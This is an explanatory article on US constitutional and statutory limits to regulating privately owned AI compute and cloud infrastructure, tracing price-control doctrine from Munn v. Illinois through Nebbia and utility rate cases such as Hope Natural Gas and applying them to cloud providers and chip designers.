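# Legal limits on government regulation of privately owned compute and cloud infrastructure

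## Compute, its owners and the kinds of rule that governments impose

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Private companies own most of it, and five American companies own more than two-thirds. Governments have begun to regulate compute. Some of their measures only require owners to hand over information about customers, while others would fix prices, stop construction or take capacity for public use. In the United States, the Constitution, acts of Congress and more than a century of court decisions limit what officials may do. Many of those decisions concern older infrastructure such as grain warehouses, railways, power companies and steel mills. The European Union and the United Kingdom have different legal texts and apply different tests.

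### From chip designer to AI developer

Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, has no chip factories and sends its designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that prints the circuits onto silicon. Printing the finest circuits requires machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. The processor is then joined to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. Finished chips are installed by the thousand in data centres. Some owners keep the machines for their own use, while cloud providers rent out computing capacity in their own data centres, a service that US rules call "infrastructure as a service". AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing capacity they use.

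Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. For contract chipmaking, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives a newer figure for TSMC, and The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) adds its rivals' shares. For the cloud, TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives newer revenue shares from Synergy Research Group, which tracks the market.

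| Step | Leading suppliers | Index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Contract chipmaking (all chips) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | about 5,300 | The Tribune |
| High-bandwidth memory | three firms, the largest with about 57% | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | about 1,300 | TelecomTV |
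| Use of leading AI models | largest firm 19% | about 1,150 | Akimitsu |

Market share in chip design is harder to establish because it depends on what is counted. Akimitsu attributes about 86 per cent of the supply of AI chips to a single firm. Epoch AI, a research group, counts total computing power instead and puts Nvidia's share at just over 60 per cent, with Google's and Amazon's own chips making up much of the rest. Nvidia's lead may be shrinking. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports a JPMorgan analysis in which Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers has fallen to 39 per cent, from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025.

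The cloud market falls below the antitrust threshold, though it is often described as an oligopoly. The three leaders contribute 26² + 19² + 16², or 1,293 points, and the smaller firms add little. The leaders' order is stable, but their shares are changing. Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* gave Amazon 29 per cent, Microsoft 20 and Google 13 only months earlier. SpaceX, which began selling cloud services in 2026, already has about 3 per cent. All these figures are shares of total cloud infrastructure revenue, of which AI-specific services make up only around a third.

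Several legal tests depend on whether the cloud is a bottleneck, meaning a facility that others need and cannot readily replace or go around. Ramzanali argues that it is an essential utility. Providers charge customers to move their data out, which discourages switching, and the three leading providers also sell AI models and applications in competition with the firms that rent from them. The evidence against this view is that new entrants are growing and taking market share from established providers. An index cannot settle the dispute, because a customer may be unable to leave one provider even in a market with ten, and a large firm may have earned its share by charging less.

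Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than cloud revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which draws on company disclosures and analysts' figures, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to some five million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Much of this computing power serves purposes other than building the most advanced models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A rule aimed at data centres therefore affects much besides AI laboratories,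 including advertising systems, search engines and ordinary business customers.

Where an owner is based matters as much as its market share. The tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain, ASML's machines and TSMC's packaging, belong to foreign companies. Akimitsu concludes that antitrust law cannot reach them and that governments must turn to export controls and industrial subsidies. The owners most likely to challenge a rule in an American court are chip designers, cloud providers and data-centre operators.

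### Why governments find compute easy to regulate

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, built the standard argument for regulating AI through hardware on the fact that chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy a data set, an algorithm or a trained model and send it across a border in minutes. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, so an inspector can find them. A seller can also withhold chips from a particular buyer. Because computing power is measurable, a legislature can set a numerical threshold in a statute, as the EU's AI Act does by attaching extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. And because so few firms supply the key parts, a regulator has few companies to deal with.

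Electricity demand makes data centres even more conspicuous. They used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023 and are projected to use 6.7 to 12 per cent in 2028, according to figures compiled by Akimitsu. A typical new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. Local planners and utility regulators therefore have a say over AI infrastructure even without a law that mentions AI.

Cloud providers are also useful to regulators because they already keep records. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that they act as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, since they can use data they largely already hold to determine whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job has used. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a modest version of this, a know-your-customer rule that would require providers to verify who their customers are and to keep or report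 that information.

The argument for governing AI through compute has weaknesses. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some powerful systems never needed much. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The paper also warns that whoever controls compute could abuse that power, and it calls for safeguards such as public consultation on new rules, limits on what regulators may demand, and review by judges. American law already provides some form of these three safeguards.

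### Six kinds of rule

Rules on compute are best grouped by what they require the owner to do or stop doing. Several of the clearest examples come from older industries.

1. Setting prices. An Illinois statute of 1871 capped what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge for storage, and the lawsuit over it produced the public-interest doctrine, under which only certain businesses were open to price regulation.
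2. Requiring access. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made telephone companies connect their networks with those of competitors.
3. Requiring reports. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
4. Restricting sale or use. US export rules bar Nvidia from selling its B200 and B300 chips to China, though smugglers have brought some in, as The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) notes.
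5. Restricting construction. The city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting new data-centre projects for a year in August 2025.
6. Commanding or seizing capacity. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike.

One measure can belong to more than one of the six kinds. Access rules tend to include some control of prices, because a duty to serve every customer means little if the owner can charge an impossible price. Current proposals for utility-style regulation of the cloud also combine the two. Ordinary government purchasing belongs to none of the six kinds. Governments are large customers for AI, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which draws on incomplete public data, identifies US federal agencies and the military as buyers. A government needs to issue a command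 only when the owner will not sell, or will not sell soon enough.

### The three questions a US court asks

A company can challenge one of these rules on three grounds. It may argue that the level of government that imposed the rule lacks the power to do so, that the legislature never authorised the official to use that power, or that the rule violates a constitutional right.

States have the police power, a general power to regulate for health, safety and welfare that does not depend on a grant from the federal Constitution. The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The most important of these for compute is the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, which the Supreme Court has read broadly since 1937. It easily covers a commercial data centre that serves customers across the country. Cities and counties have whatever authority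 their state gives them. A higher government's law can also pre-empt, or displace, state and local rules.

Many disputes over presidential action are settled by whether the action was authorised. A president or an agency needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, however good the reason for acting. In June 1952 six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Truman had no such authority to seize the country's steel mills, and the mills went back to their owners. Justice Black, who wrote the Court's opinion, had no doubt that Congress could have authorised the seizure.

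The rights that matter most for compute are freedom of speech, protection against unreasonable searches, payment for property the government takes, and due process. Companies can invoke all four. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment bars the states from doing so. Due process requires fair procedure, which usually means notice and a fair hearing. Courts also read it to require an adequate reason for a law, and how good the reason must be depends on what the law burdens.

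Courts review most economic laws under the rational-basis test, which is easy to meet because a law passes if it could reasonably serve a legitimate aim. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that required some operators of satellite television systems in apartment buildings to obtain a local franchise but exempted others with much the same equipment. The Court upheld the distinction and held that challengers must refute every conceivable justification, including ones that legislators never considered and that no evidence supports.

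Heightened scrutiny shifts the burden to the government, which must justify a law that restricts a protected right. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important aim and a means that fits it closely, while strict scrutiny requires a compelling aim and a means narrowly tailored to it. In 1994, a year after *Beach*, the Court considered a federal rule that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny because the rule affected speech, found the evidence insufficient and sent the case back to the lower court. They upheld the rule in 1997, by five votes to four, after far more evidence had been added to the record.

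The two cases involved nearly the same industry, over which Congress had wide power, but different kinds of interest were at stake. A data-centre owner who can argue only that a rule is expensive or foolish will almost always lose, but if the owner persuades the court that the rule restricts speech, the government must prove its case.

### Forbidden rules and rules that the government must pay for

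When an owner shows that a rule exceeds the government's power, lacks authorisation or violates free speech, the government must usually stop enforcing it and cannot keep it in place by offering money. The Fifth Amendment, however, allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, so an owner who proves a taking normally receives payment rather than the property back. The Supreme Court explained in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005) that the duty to pay presupposes that the government has acted properly, and that no amount of compensation can authorise an action so arbitrary that it violates due process.

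If Congress reserved a fifth of every large data centre for university researchers and a court treated the law as a taking, the researchers could keep their share, but the Treasury would owe the owners its value. It might take time to determine whom to pay. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria, and it notes that outside investors or property developers own part of some data centres and that others serve as collateral for loans.

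## Businesses affected with a public interest, from Munn to Nebbia

A price cap limits what the owner of a data centre may charge but leaves the owner in possession of it. Between 1877 and 1934, US courts normally upheld such a cap only if the business was "affected with a public interest", a phrase judges took from a seventeenth-century English treatise. This doctrine no longer restricts legislatures, but people who want the cloud regulated like a utility still borrow its reasoning, and some lawyers want courts to police economic laws again.

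### Hale's wharves and ferries

Sir Matthew Hale, Lord Chief Justice of England in the 1670s, wrote that a man who built a wharf for his own advantage could charge whatever he and his customers agreed on. But he could charge only reasonable and moderate rates if everyone who came to the port had to use his wharf, either because the Crown had licensed no other or because no other existed, as might happen in a new port. Ferries were more tightly controlled. Nobody could run one for the general public without a royal charter or a very old customary right, though anyone could keep a boat for himself and his family. The operator of a public ferry had to keep the boat in order, turn up at the proper times and charge a reasonable toll.

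Hale therefore gave two reasons for limiting an owner's charges: a privilege from the state, and the lack of any alternative. Both applied in an 1810 English case about the London Dock Company, whose warehouses were the only ones allowed to store certain imported wines before the importer had paid duty. The judges held that the company had a virtual monopoly and could charge only a reasonable rent. Chief Justice Morrison Waite quoted Hale and the wine case at length in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that founded the American doctrine.

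### The Chicago grain elevators

By the 1870s, grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago on its way to the Atlantic coast. Steam-driven machinery lifted it from railway cars into the bins of warehouses called elevators, and later emptied it into ships. One elevator could hold up to a million bushels. The operators could not keep each owner's grain separate, so they mixed grain of the same grade and issued receipts, which merchants treated much like bank notes, according to American Heritage. In 1874 Chicago had fourteen elevators, owned by about thirty people and controlled by nine firms. The firms agreed on their charges every year and published them in the newspapers in January.

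The Illinois statute of 1871 applied to elevators in cities of at least 100,000 people. It capped charges at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each additional fifteen, according to the Supreme Court's report of *Munn*. The firms had been charging two cents a bushel for the first twenty days. Operators also had to obtain a licence and post a $10,000 bond. Ira Munn and George Scott, who had built the North-western Elevator in 1862 with their own money, did not obtain a licence and kept charging the agreed rates. A Chicago court fined them $100. They argued that Illinois had deprived them of their property without due process of law.

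The warehouse owners in Munn v. Illinois lost by seven votes to two. Oxford University Press's introduction to the case dates the decision to 1 March 1877. Chief Justice Waite began by noting that legislatures in England and America had long fixed the charges of ferrymen, carriers, millers and bakers. Congress, while bound by the Fifth Amendment, had let the city of Washington set fees for private wharves and for sweeping chimneys. The Fourteenth Amendment used the same words about due process, so Waite concluded that it could not have outlawed a practice that everyone had accepted under the Fifth.

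Waite then drew on Hale to reason that an owner who devotes property to a use in which the public has an interest in effect grants the public an interest in that use, and must accept public control until the owner ends the use. The elevators qualified because they stood in the "gateway of commerce" and charged a toll on every bushel that passed, and because nine firms that agreed on prices could amount to a virtual monopoly.

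Several other points in the Supreme Court's reasoning would help a government regulate a young industry. Waite thought it irrelevant that the elevator business was new and that no earlier statute had been quite like this one. It also didn't matter that Munn and Scott had invested before the law existed, because they had built subject to the state's power to regulate. If any set of facts could justify the law, the justices would presume that those facts existed. Waite admitted that legislatures might abuse the power, but said people should seek protection at the polls, not in the courts.

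Justice Stephen Field thought this reasoning had no limit. He wrote in dissent that the public had a greater interest in houses than in grain stores, so Waite's principle would let a legislature fix every rent in the state, as well as the price of cloth, machinery or books. Field accepted that the police power let a state require thick walls, fire exits and clean premises, since such rules protect other people, but he saw no connection between safety and the price of storage. He read Hale's rule as covering only owners who held some privilege from the government or had dedicated their property to the public. He also thought it was not enough that Munn and Scott kept their building, because property is valuable for its use and its income.

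*Munn* can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading it covers only bottlenecks, and the result depended on the nine firms and their shared price list. The broad reading relies on Waite's statement that property acquires a public interest whenever its use affects "the community at large", which is true of almost any large business. For the next half-century judges chose between these readings case by case.

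### From grain to fire insurance

The Court at first moved toward the broad reading. In *Brass v. Stoeser* (1894), it upheld a cap on storage charges in North Dakota, where small elevators were spread across farm country and anyone could buy cheap land and build another. Twenty years later, Kansas defended a law under which its insurance superintendent had ordered a 12 per cent cut in many fire-insurance rates. An insurer has no wharf or elevator that customers must pass through. The German Alliance company held no franchise (a state grant of special privileges) and had no duty to insure everyone who asked. It argued that customers have no right to a regulated price for a service they have no right to demand.

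The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *German Alliance Insurance v. Lewis* (1914). Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that the business was fundamental and that property was only its instrument. Fire insurance mattered to the public because it spread losses across the country and because merchants needed it to obtain credit. Each policy also depended on other customers' premiums, which made insurance unlike an ordinary sale. McKenna added that insurers settled their rates among themselves, so an applicant could only accept the price or go without. He read *Brass* as removing any monopoly requirement. Justice Joseph Lamar dissented, arguing that if a state could fix the price of a contract this private, it could fix the price of everything.

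In 1921 the Supreme Court upheld temporary rent control in Washington, D.C., in *Block v. Hirsh*. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a business that was purely private at one time or place could acquire a public interest at another. The law was due to expire after two years, and later opinions treated it as an exception for emergencies.

### How the doctrine became a restraint

In 1920 Kansas declared the production of food, clothing and fuel to be affected with a public interest and gave a special tribunal power to settle wage disputes in those industries. The tribunal ordered a small meat-packing firm to raise its wages, though the firm had lost $100,000 the year before. In *Chas. Wolff Packing Company v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the order violated due process. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that a legislature could not settle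 whether a business was public by declaring it so, because judges would look at the circumstances for themselves. In *Munn*, Chief Justice Waite had instead presumed that facts justifying the regulation existed.

Taft sorted the businesses open to special regulation into three classes:

- businesses that operate under a public grant of privileges and owe service to any member of the public, such as railways and utilities;
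- a few occupations regulated since the earliest times, such as inns, cabs and grist mills;
- businesses that began as private and came to hold a "peculiar relation to the public", such as the Chicago elevators and fire insurance.

Taft explained that in nearly all the businesses that had become public, people could not do without the service and would face exorbitant charges and arbitrary control if nobody regulated it. An ordinary manufacturer or shopkeeper could choose whether to sell. Taft did not decide whether meat-packing had become public, because the Kansas law went too far either way. It was meant to keep firms running on the state's terms, but an owner whose business had become public through changed conditions could "stop at will". Only an owner who had accepted a duty of continuous service, as a railway does with its franchise, had to keep operating.

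The Supreme Court struck down four more state laws in the next nine years. In *Tyson v. Banton* (1927), it overturned a New York law that barred ticket brokers from reselling theatre tickets for more than fifty cents above the printed price. Justice George Sutherland wrote that neither a company's size nor the public's concern about it was enough to make it a business affected with a public interest. He called the insurance case the extreme limit of the doctrine. In *Ribnik v. McBride* (1928), he accepted that New Jersey could license employment agencies and punish fraud, but denied that it could limit their fees.

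Tennessee then tried to fix the price of petrol, and its lawyers argued that people bought enormous quantities and that commerce could not run without it. In *Williams v. Standard Oil Co.* (1929), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because the test was the character of the business, regardless of its extent. *New State Ice v. Liebmann* (1932) concerned an Oklahoma law that controlled entry by requiring anyone who wanted to make and sell ice to prove that the community needed another plant. Sutherland called ice-making an ordinary business and objected that the licence protected existing firms from competition.

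The dissenters attacked the doctrine itself. In *Tyson*, Holmes thought the idea that a business had been dedicated to the public was a fiction that made regulation sound kinder to the people subject to it. In his view, a state legislature could do what it saw fit unless a constitution expressly forbade it. In *Ribnik*, Justice Harlan Stone tried to draw a workable rule from the Supreme Court's cases. He read them as allowing price control whenever circumstances seriously weakened competition and left buyers or sellers at such a bargaining disadvantage that the whole community might suffer. Justice Louis Brandeis went further in the ice case and wrote that the separate category of public businesses rested on a historical mistake.

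### The price of milk

During the Depression, New York's dairy farmers earned less for milk than it cost to produce, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *Nebbia v. People of New York*. State officials feared that ruinous competition would endanger the supply. In 1933 the legislature created a Milk Control Board, which set the retail price of a quart at nine cents. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, making the bread effectively free. A court convicted him and fined him five dollars.

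In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Nebbia's conviction under a milk price law by five votes to four. He should have won under the tests of the 1920s, because milk dealers held no franchise, nobody alleged a monopoly, and selling groceries was an ordinary trade. Justice Owen Roberts conceded that the dairy industry was not a public utility in the usual sense, but held that this made no difference. He wrote that there was "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest, and that the phrase meant only that an industry was subject to control for an adequate reason. A price law satisfied due process if it had a reasonable relation to a proper purpose and was neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. The principle covered minimum prices as well as maximum ones.

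Justice James McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, wanted the Court to ask whether the law would work. He objected that a higher price in shops did not guarantee the farmer anything and stopped a willing grocer from selling to a family that could not afford nine cents. *Nebbia v. New York and Business Affected with the Public Interest*, a law-review note, called the earlier practice a "judicial incantation" that judges had required before they would let a state regulate prices.

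The Supreme Court still enforced freedom of contract in some cases after *Nebbia*. In 1936 it struck down New York's minimum wage for women, a position it abandoned the next year. It had not overruled *Ribnik* either, and in 1940 Nebraska's highest court relied on that case to reject a law that capped an employment agency's fee at a tenth of the worker's first month's pay. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Olsen v. Nebraska* (1941). Justice William Douglas wrote that the Court had drifted so far from *Ribnik* that it no longer controlled. The agencies had argued that competition already kept their fees in check. Douglas replied that the state did not have to prove that abuses persisted despite competition, and that the need for the law was a question for the legislature.

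### A cloud provider and a chip designer under each test

If a state capped the hourly rent for AI computing capacity, or Congress capped the price of AI chips, judges would disagree about whether the cap was constitutional under the older tests but not under *Nebbia*.

| Test | Cloud provider | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|
| *Munn*: a gateway with a virtual monopoly | Arguable | Weak |
| *Wolff*: a public grant with a duty to serve | No, unless a statute or contract creates one | No |
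| *Wolff*: a trade regulated since the earliest times | No | No |
| *Wolff*: a private business that has become public | Arguable | Doubtful |
| *Nebbia*: a reasonable means to a proper end | Yes | Yes |

Cloud providers most resemble Chicago's grain elevators when a customer's data are already stored with one provider. The fee for moving data out resembles a toll, and three providers take most of the revenue. But the elevator firms fixed their rates jointly and western grain had few other routes to the sea, whereas the leading cloud providers set their prices separately and face new entrants. An AI laboratory that rents billions of dollars of capacity can also bargain in a way that a wheat farmer could not, though a small firm mostly pays the list price.

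A judge who followed *Munn* and *Brass* would leave those facts to the legislature and uphold the cap, while one who followed *Wolff* and *Tyson* would assess them independently and might find that competition still worked. The dispute is therefore partly about the state of the cloud market and partly about whether courts or legislatures should assess it.

Permits and public benefits make it harder to say whether a data centre has received a public grant. A data centre needs planning permission and a grid connection, and many receive tax exemptions. Sutherland dealt with a similar issue in *Tyson*, where he held that a theatre's licence did not oblige it to admit everyone. Field's dissent in *Munn* is less helpful to the data-centre owner, because he thought even a small privilege, such as a cab driver's use of a reserved stand on a public street, justified control of fares. A state that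 had given a cloud provider public land or a special right of way could therefore cite Field against the provider, even though his was the opinion in *Munn* most protective of property.

A chip designer such as Nvidia resembles Hale's wharf less closely, because it sells goods rather than handling other people's trade. Its customers may regard its chips as indispensable, but Tennessee made the same claim for petrol and lost. A government could instead rely on Stone's dissent, since Nvidia dominates the market and buyers have had to wait for scarce chips. But Nvidia would cite its falling share of future deals as evidence of competition.

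A company that runs data centres only for its own products would fall outside *Munn*, as would a man who kept a boat only for his family. Price control under *Munn* also could not by itself guarantee supply, because the older cases let an owner withdraw property from public use. A cloud company could respond to a price cap by renting out nothing and keeping its chips for its own models.

Under *Nebbia*, none of these distinctions decides the case. A legislature might want to help start-ups afford computing, stop providers from exploiting customers who cannot leave, or steady a market that swings between shortage and glut. Each is a proper purpose, and a price limit is a plausible means. After *Olsen*, the government need not show that the cloud is a bottleneck or that competition has failed. It could also set a minimum price to protect smaller providers. An owner could not claim that its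 kind of business was exempt from price control, but it could still object that a cap was confiscatory (so low that it took property without fair payment) or violated another right.

### The phrase as an argument for legislation

The Constitution no longer requires a business to be "affected with a public interest" before the government can regulate it, but the idea is still used to justify passing laws. Congress declared the sale of electricity for distribution to the public to be affected with a public interest in 1935, and did the same for natural gas in 1938, although *Nebbia* had already made the formula unnecessary. Ramzanali's case for treating the cloud as an essential utility belongs to the same tradition. Justice Clarence Thomas also drew on that tradition in a 2021 opinion about digital platforms and the duties of common carriers, which are businesses that must serve all customers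 on reasonable terms.

Whether a legislature should regulate and whether the Constitution allows it to are questions that call for different evidence. A legislature has a good reason to act if three providers control a facility that others cannot replace, and a good reason to hold back if the market is competitive. Neither finding adds to its constitutional power or makes regulation unconstitutional.

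### Whether courts should protect economic liberty again

Some lawyers think *Nebbia* gave the government too much power over business. Randy Barnett, in *Restoring the Lost Constitution* (2004), proposes a presumption of liberty under which the government would have to justify a restriction on economic freedom as necessary and proper. Richard Epstein's *The Classical Liberal Constitution* (2014) would keep the narrow reading of *Munn*, under which the state could control a monopolist's prices but would have to leave competitive businesses alone. If judges adopted Epstein's rule, a cloud provider's market share would be evidence of whether the Constitution allowed the state to control its prices.

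The strongest practical argument on this side is that firms use regulation against their rivals. A large independent dairy in Arizona had relied on an exemption from milk-pricing rules to undercut its competitors. In *Hettinga v. United States* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld a law that removed the exemption. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this result, but wrote separately that courts had abandoned the victims of such laws since the 1930s, and she named *Nebbia* as part of that retreat. Large cloud companies might likewise welcome a licensing system that is too expensive for newcomers.

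Opponents of a revival come from both left and right. Robert Bork, a conservative judge and scholar, argued in *The Tempting of America* (1990) that the Constitution contains no general freedom of contract and that judges who enforced one were imposing their own economics. Cass Sunstein objected in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that the old Court treated the distribution of wealth under the common law as natural, when legal rules had produced it. Waite had made a related point in *Munn*, writing that nobody has a vested interest in a rule of the common law.

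The record from 1914 to 1932 supports the opponents of reviving the test. Judges let states regulate insurance premiums but not employment agents' fees, though job seekers were probably in a weaker position than merchants buying insurance. A company could not have predicted those results from the phrase "affected with a public interest". Reviving the test for compute would mean years of litigation over what counts as a market before any price law took effect. A narrower form of review, aimed at laws whose only purpose is to shield existing firms, avoids much of that difficulty. The federal appeals court for Louisiana took this approach in 2013, when it ruled for a group of monks and struck down a rule that let only licensed funeral directors sell coffins. But other federal appeals courts have held that protecting a local industry is a legitimate aim.

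State constitutions can also impose a stricter test than *Nebbia*. In *Patel v. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation* (2015), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a requirement that people who remove eyebrow hair with thread complete 750 hours of training. The court asked whether the rule's actual effect was so burdensome as to be oppressive in light of the state's interest. A price law in Texas, which has some of the country's largest AI data centres, could therefore face a stricter test in state court than in federal court.

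## Price regulation and the lowest rate the Constitution allows

After *Nebbia*, a legislature may cap the price of almost anything, including an hour's use of an AI chip, as long as the cap is not confiscatory. In disputes over railways, waterworks, gas and telephones, judges worked out how low a cap can go before it becomes confiscatory. Since 1944 they have set that limit low, and a company that is free to leave the market has trouble using it to challenge a cap.

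### How a regulator sets a rate

Regulators traditionally start from a company's costs and work out how much revenue it needs in a year:

R = E + D + T + rB

R is the revenue the company may collect, E its running costs, D the year's depreciation (the part of the equipment's cost used up that year) and T its taxes. B is the rate base, the value of the investment on which the company may earn a return, and r is the allowed rate of return. Dividing R by expected sales gives a price.

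In 1942 the Federal Power Commission applied these steps to Hope Natural Gas, a West Virginia company that sold most of its gas to distributors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), the Commission began with the $52.0m that the company's interstate plant had actually cost. It subtracted $22.3m for wear and for gas already extracted, then added $4.1m for working capital and similar items, which made B $33.7m. A return of 6.5 per cent came to about $2.2m a year. With $13.5m for the other terms, the company could collect about $15.7m, or $3.6m less than before. Hope had asked for 8 per cent on a base of $66m, derived from the cost of rebuilding its system at current prices. That would have more than doubled its return.

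The same arithmetic applies to compute. In a hypothetical example that ignores taxes, a company pays $400m for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators (AI chips) and spends $60m a year to run it. Customers use the cluster 80 per cent of the time, or 70.08 million chip-hours a year. Each year, the regulator allows a 10 per cent return on the cluster's book value at the start of that year, which is its original cost minus the depreciation already charged.

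| Year and method | Running costs | Depreciation | Return | Permitted revenue | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, five-year life | $60m | $80m | $40m | $180m | $2.57 |
| Year one, three-year life | $60m | $133m | $40m | $233m | $3.33 |
| Year three, five-year life, original cost | $60m | $80m | $24m | $164m | $2.34 |
| Year three, five-year life, replacement cost halved | $60m | $40m | $12m | $112m | $1.60 |

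Cutting the assumed life of the same machines from five years to three raises the first-year price by 30 per cent. With a five-year life, the cluster still has a book value of $240m at the start of year three. If new chips can then do the same work for half the money, a regulator who values the cluster at replacement cost will halve both the remaining base and the depreciation. The price falls to $1.60, and the owner never recovers $120m of book value.

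### Fair value

In *Munn*, Chief Justice Waite told aggrieved owners to seek help at the polls. By 1890 the Supreme Court had changed its position, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Smyth v. Ames*, and federal judges began to review rates themselves. In the 1898 case itself, the justices struck down Nebraska's railway rates because the rates denied the companies a fair return on the "fair value" of the property they used for the public.

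The Court's list of evidence on fair value included the original cost of construction, spending on improvements, the market value of the company's stocks and bonds, the present cost of building the same line, its likely earnings and its operating expenses. The justices assigned no weights to these items and added that other matters might count. They declined to rely on invested capital because companies could inflate that figure on paper, and customers would then pay dividends on money that nobody had spent.

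Each side favoured whichever measure of value suited it at current prices. William Jennings Bryan, arguing for Nebraska, insisted on valuing the railways at the cost of rebuilding them, which had fallen. By the 1920s construction costs had risen, and the utilities' lawyers were demanding the same measure. Customers of an AI cluster would likewise favour replacement cost when chips became cheaper, while its owner would favour it when a shortage pushed chip prices up.

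*Bluefield Water Works v. Public Service Commission* (1923) concerned a West Virginia water company whose system was valued at between $365,000 and nearly $1.2m, depending on the method. The state commission chose $460,000. The Supreme Court held that the commission had given too little weight to the rise in prices since the First World War, and that a 6 per cent return was too low. A utility was entitled to earn what other businesses in the same region with similar risks were earning, and enough to keep its credit sound, but it had no constitutional right to the profits of highly profitable or speculative ventures. Under that standard, a cloud provider could seek a return that reflected the risk of owning AI chips, but not the high profit margins of an AI boom.

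Justice Louis Brandeis set out the case against fair value the same year. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court retold his example of a $1m plant whose investors needed $90,000 a year. If the plant's value fell to $600,000 when similar investments earned 6 per cent, the Constitution required only $36,000, and the company might go bankrupt through no fault of its own. If the value rose to $1.75m when similar investments earned 8 per cent, customers had to pay $140,000. Brandeis wanted regulators to base rates on the money owners had prudently invested, at its original cost, which would reduce utilities' risk but also deny them windfalls.

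### The end result in Hope

A federal appeals court set aside the Federal Power Commission's rate order against Hope Natural Gas because the order ignored the present fair value of the company's property. The Supreme Court restored the order in 1944. Justice William Douglas reasoned that a business's value depends on its earnings, which depend on the rates it may charge, so a regulator who used value to set rates would already be assuming what the rates should be. Regulators also could not look up a market price, because utilities seldom sold their plants.

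Douglas therefore told judges to review the result of a rate order, not the method behind it. If the total effect was reasonable, flaws in the calculation did not matter, and anyone attacking the order carried a heavy burden. Investors had a legitimate interest in rates that let the company operate successfully, keep its finances sound, attract capital and compensate them for their risks. Such rates were valid even if they produced only a meagre return on "fair value".

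Hope Natural Gas passed that test easily. It had paid more than $97m in cash dividends over four decades and earned back its owners' investment nearly seven times. Measured against the company's own $66m valuation, its recent return had averaged only 3.27 per cent, yet it had maintained its plant well and never asked for an increase. The Court took this as a sign that the valuation was inflated. A cloud provider that complained of a price cap while borrowing at low interest rates and ordering more chips would invite the same inference.

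### One price for a whole gas field

Hope sold gas through an established network to affiliated distributors. The companies that found the gas, by contrast, competed intensely, held no franchise and often drilled dry wells, and the Commission struggled to regulate them. Many produced oil and gas from the same well, so nobody could say how much of the cost belonged to the gas. Calculating each producer's costs separately overwhelmed the Commission, so in 1960 it began to set maximum prices for whole producing areas instead.

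In the *Permian Basin Area Rate Cases* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the first set of area prices, which covered parts of Texas and New Mexico. In Texas, gas from wells newly committed to the interstate market could sell for 16.5 cents per thousand cubic feet and most other gas for 14.5 cents. The Commission reasoned that a higher price would encourage companies to look for new gas but was unnecessary for gas they had already found. Both prices included a 12 per cent return on average investment in production, which was higher than a pipeline's usual return because exploration was risky.

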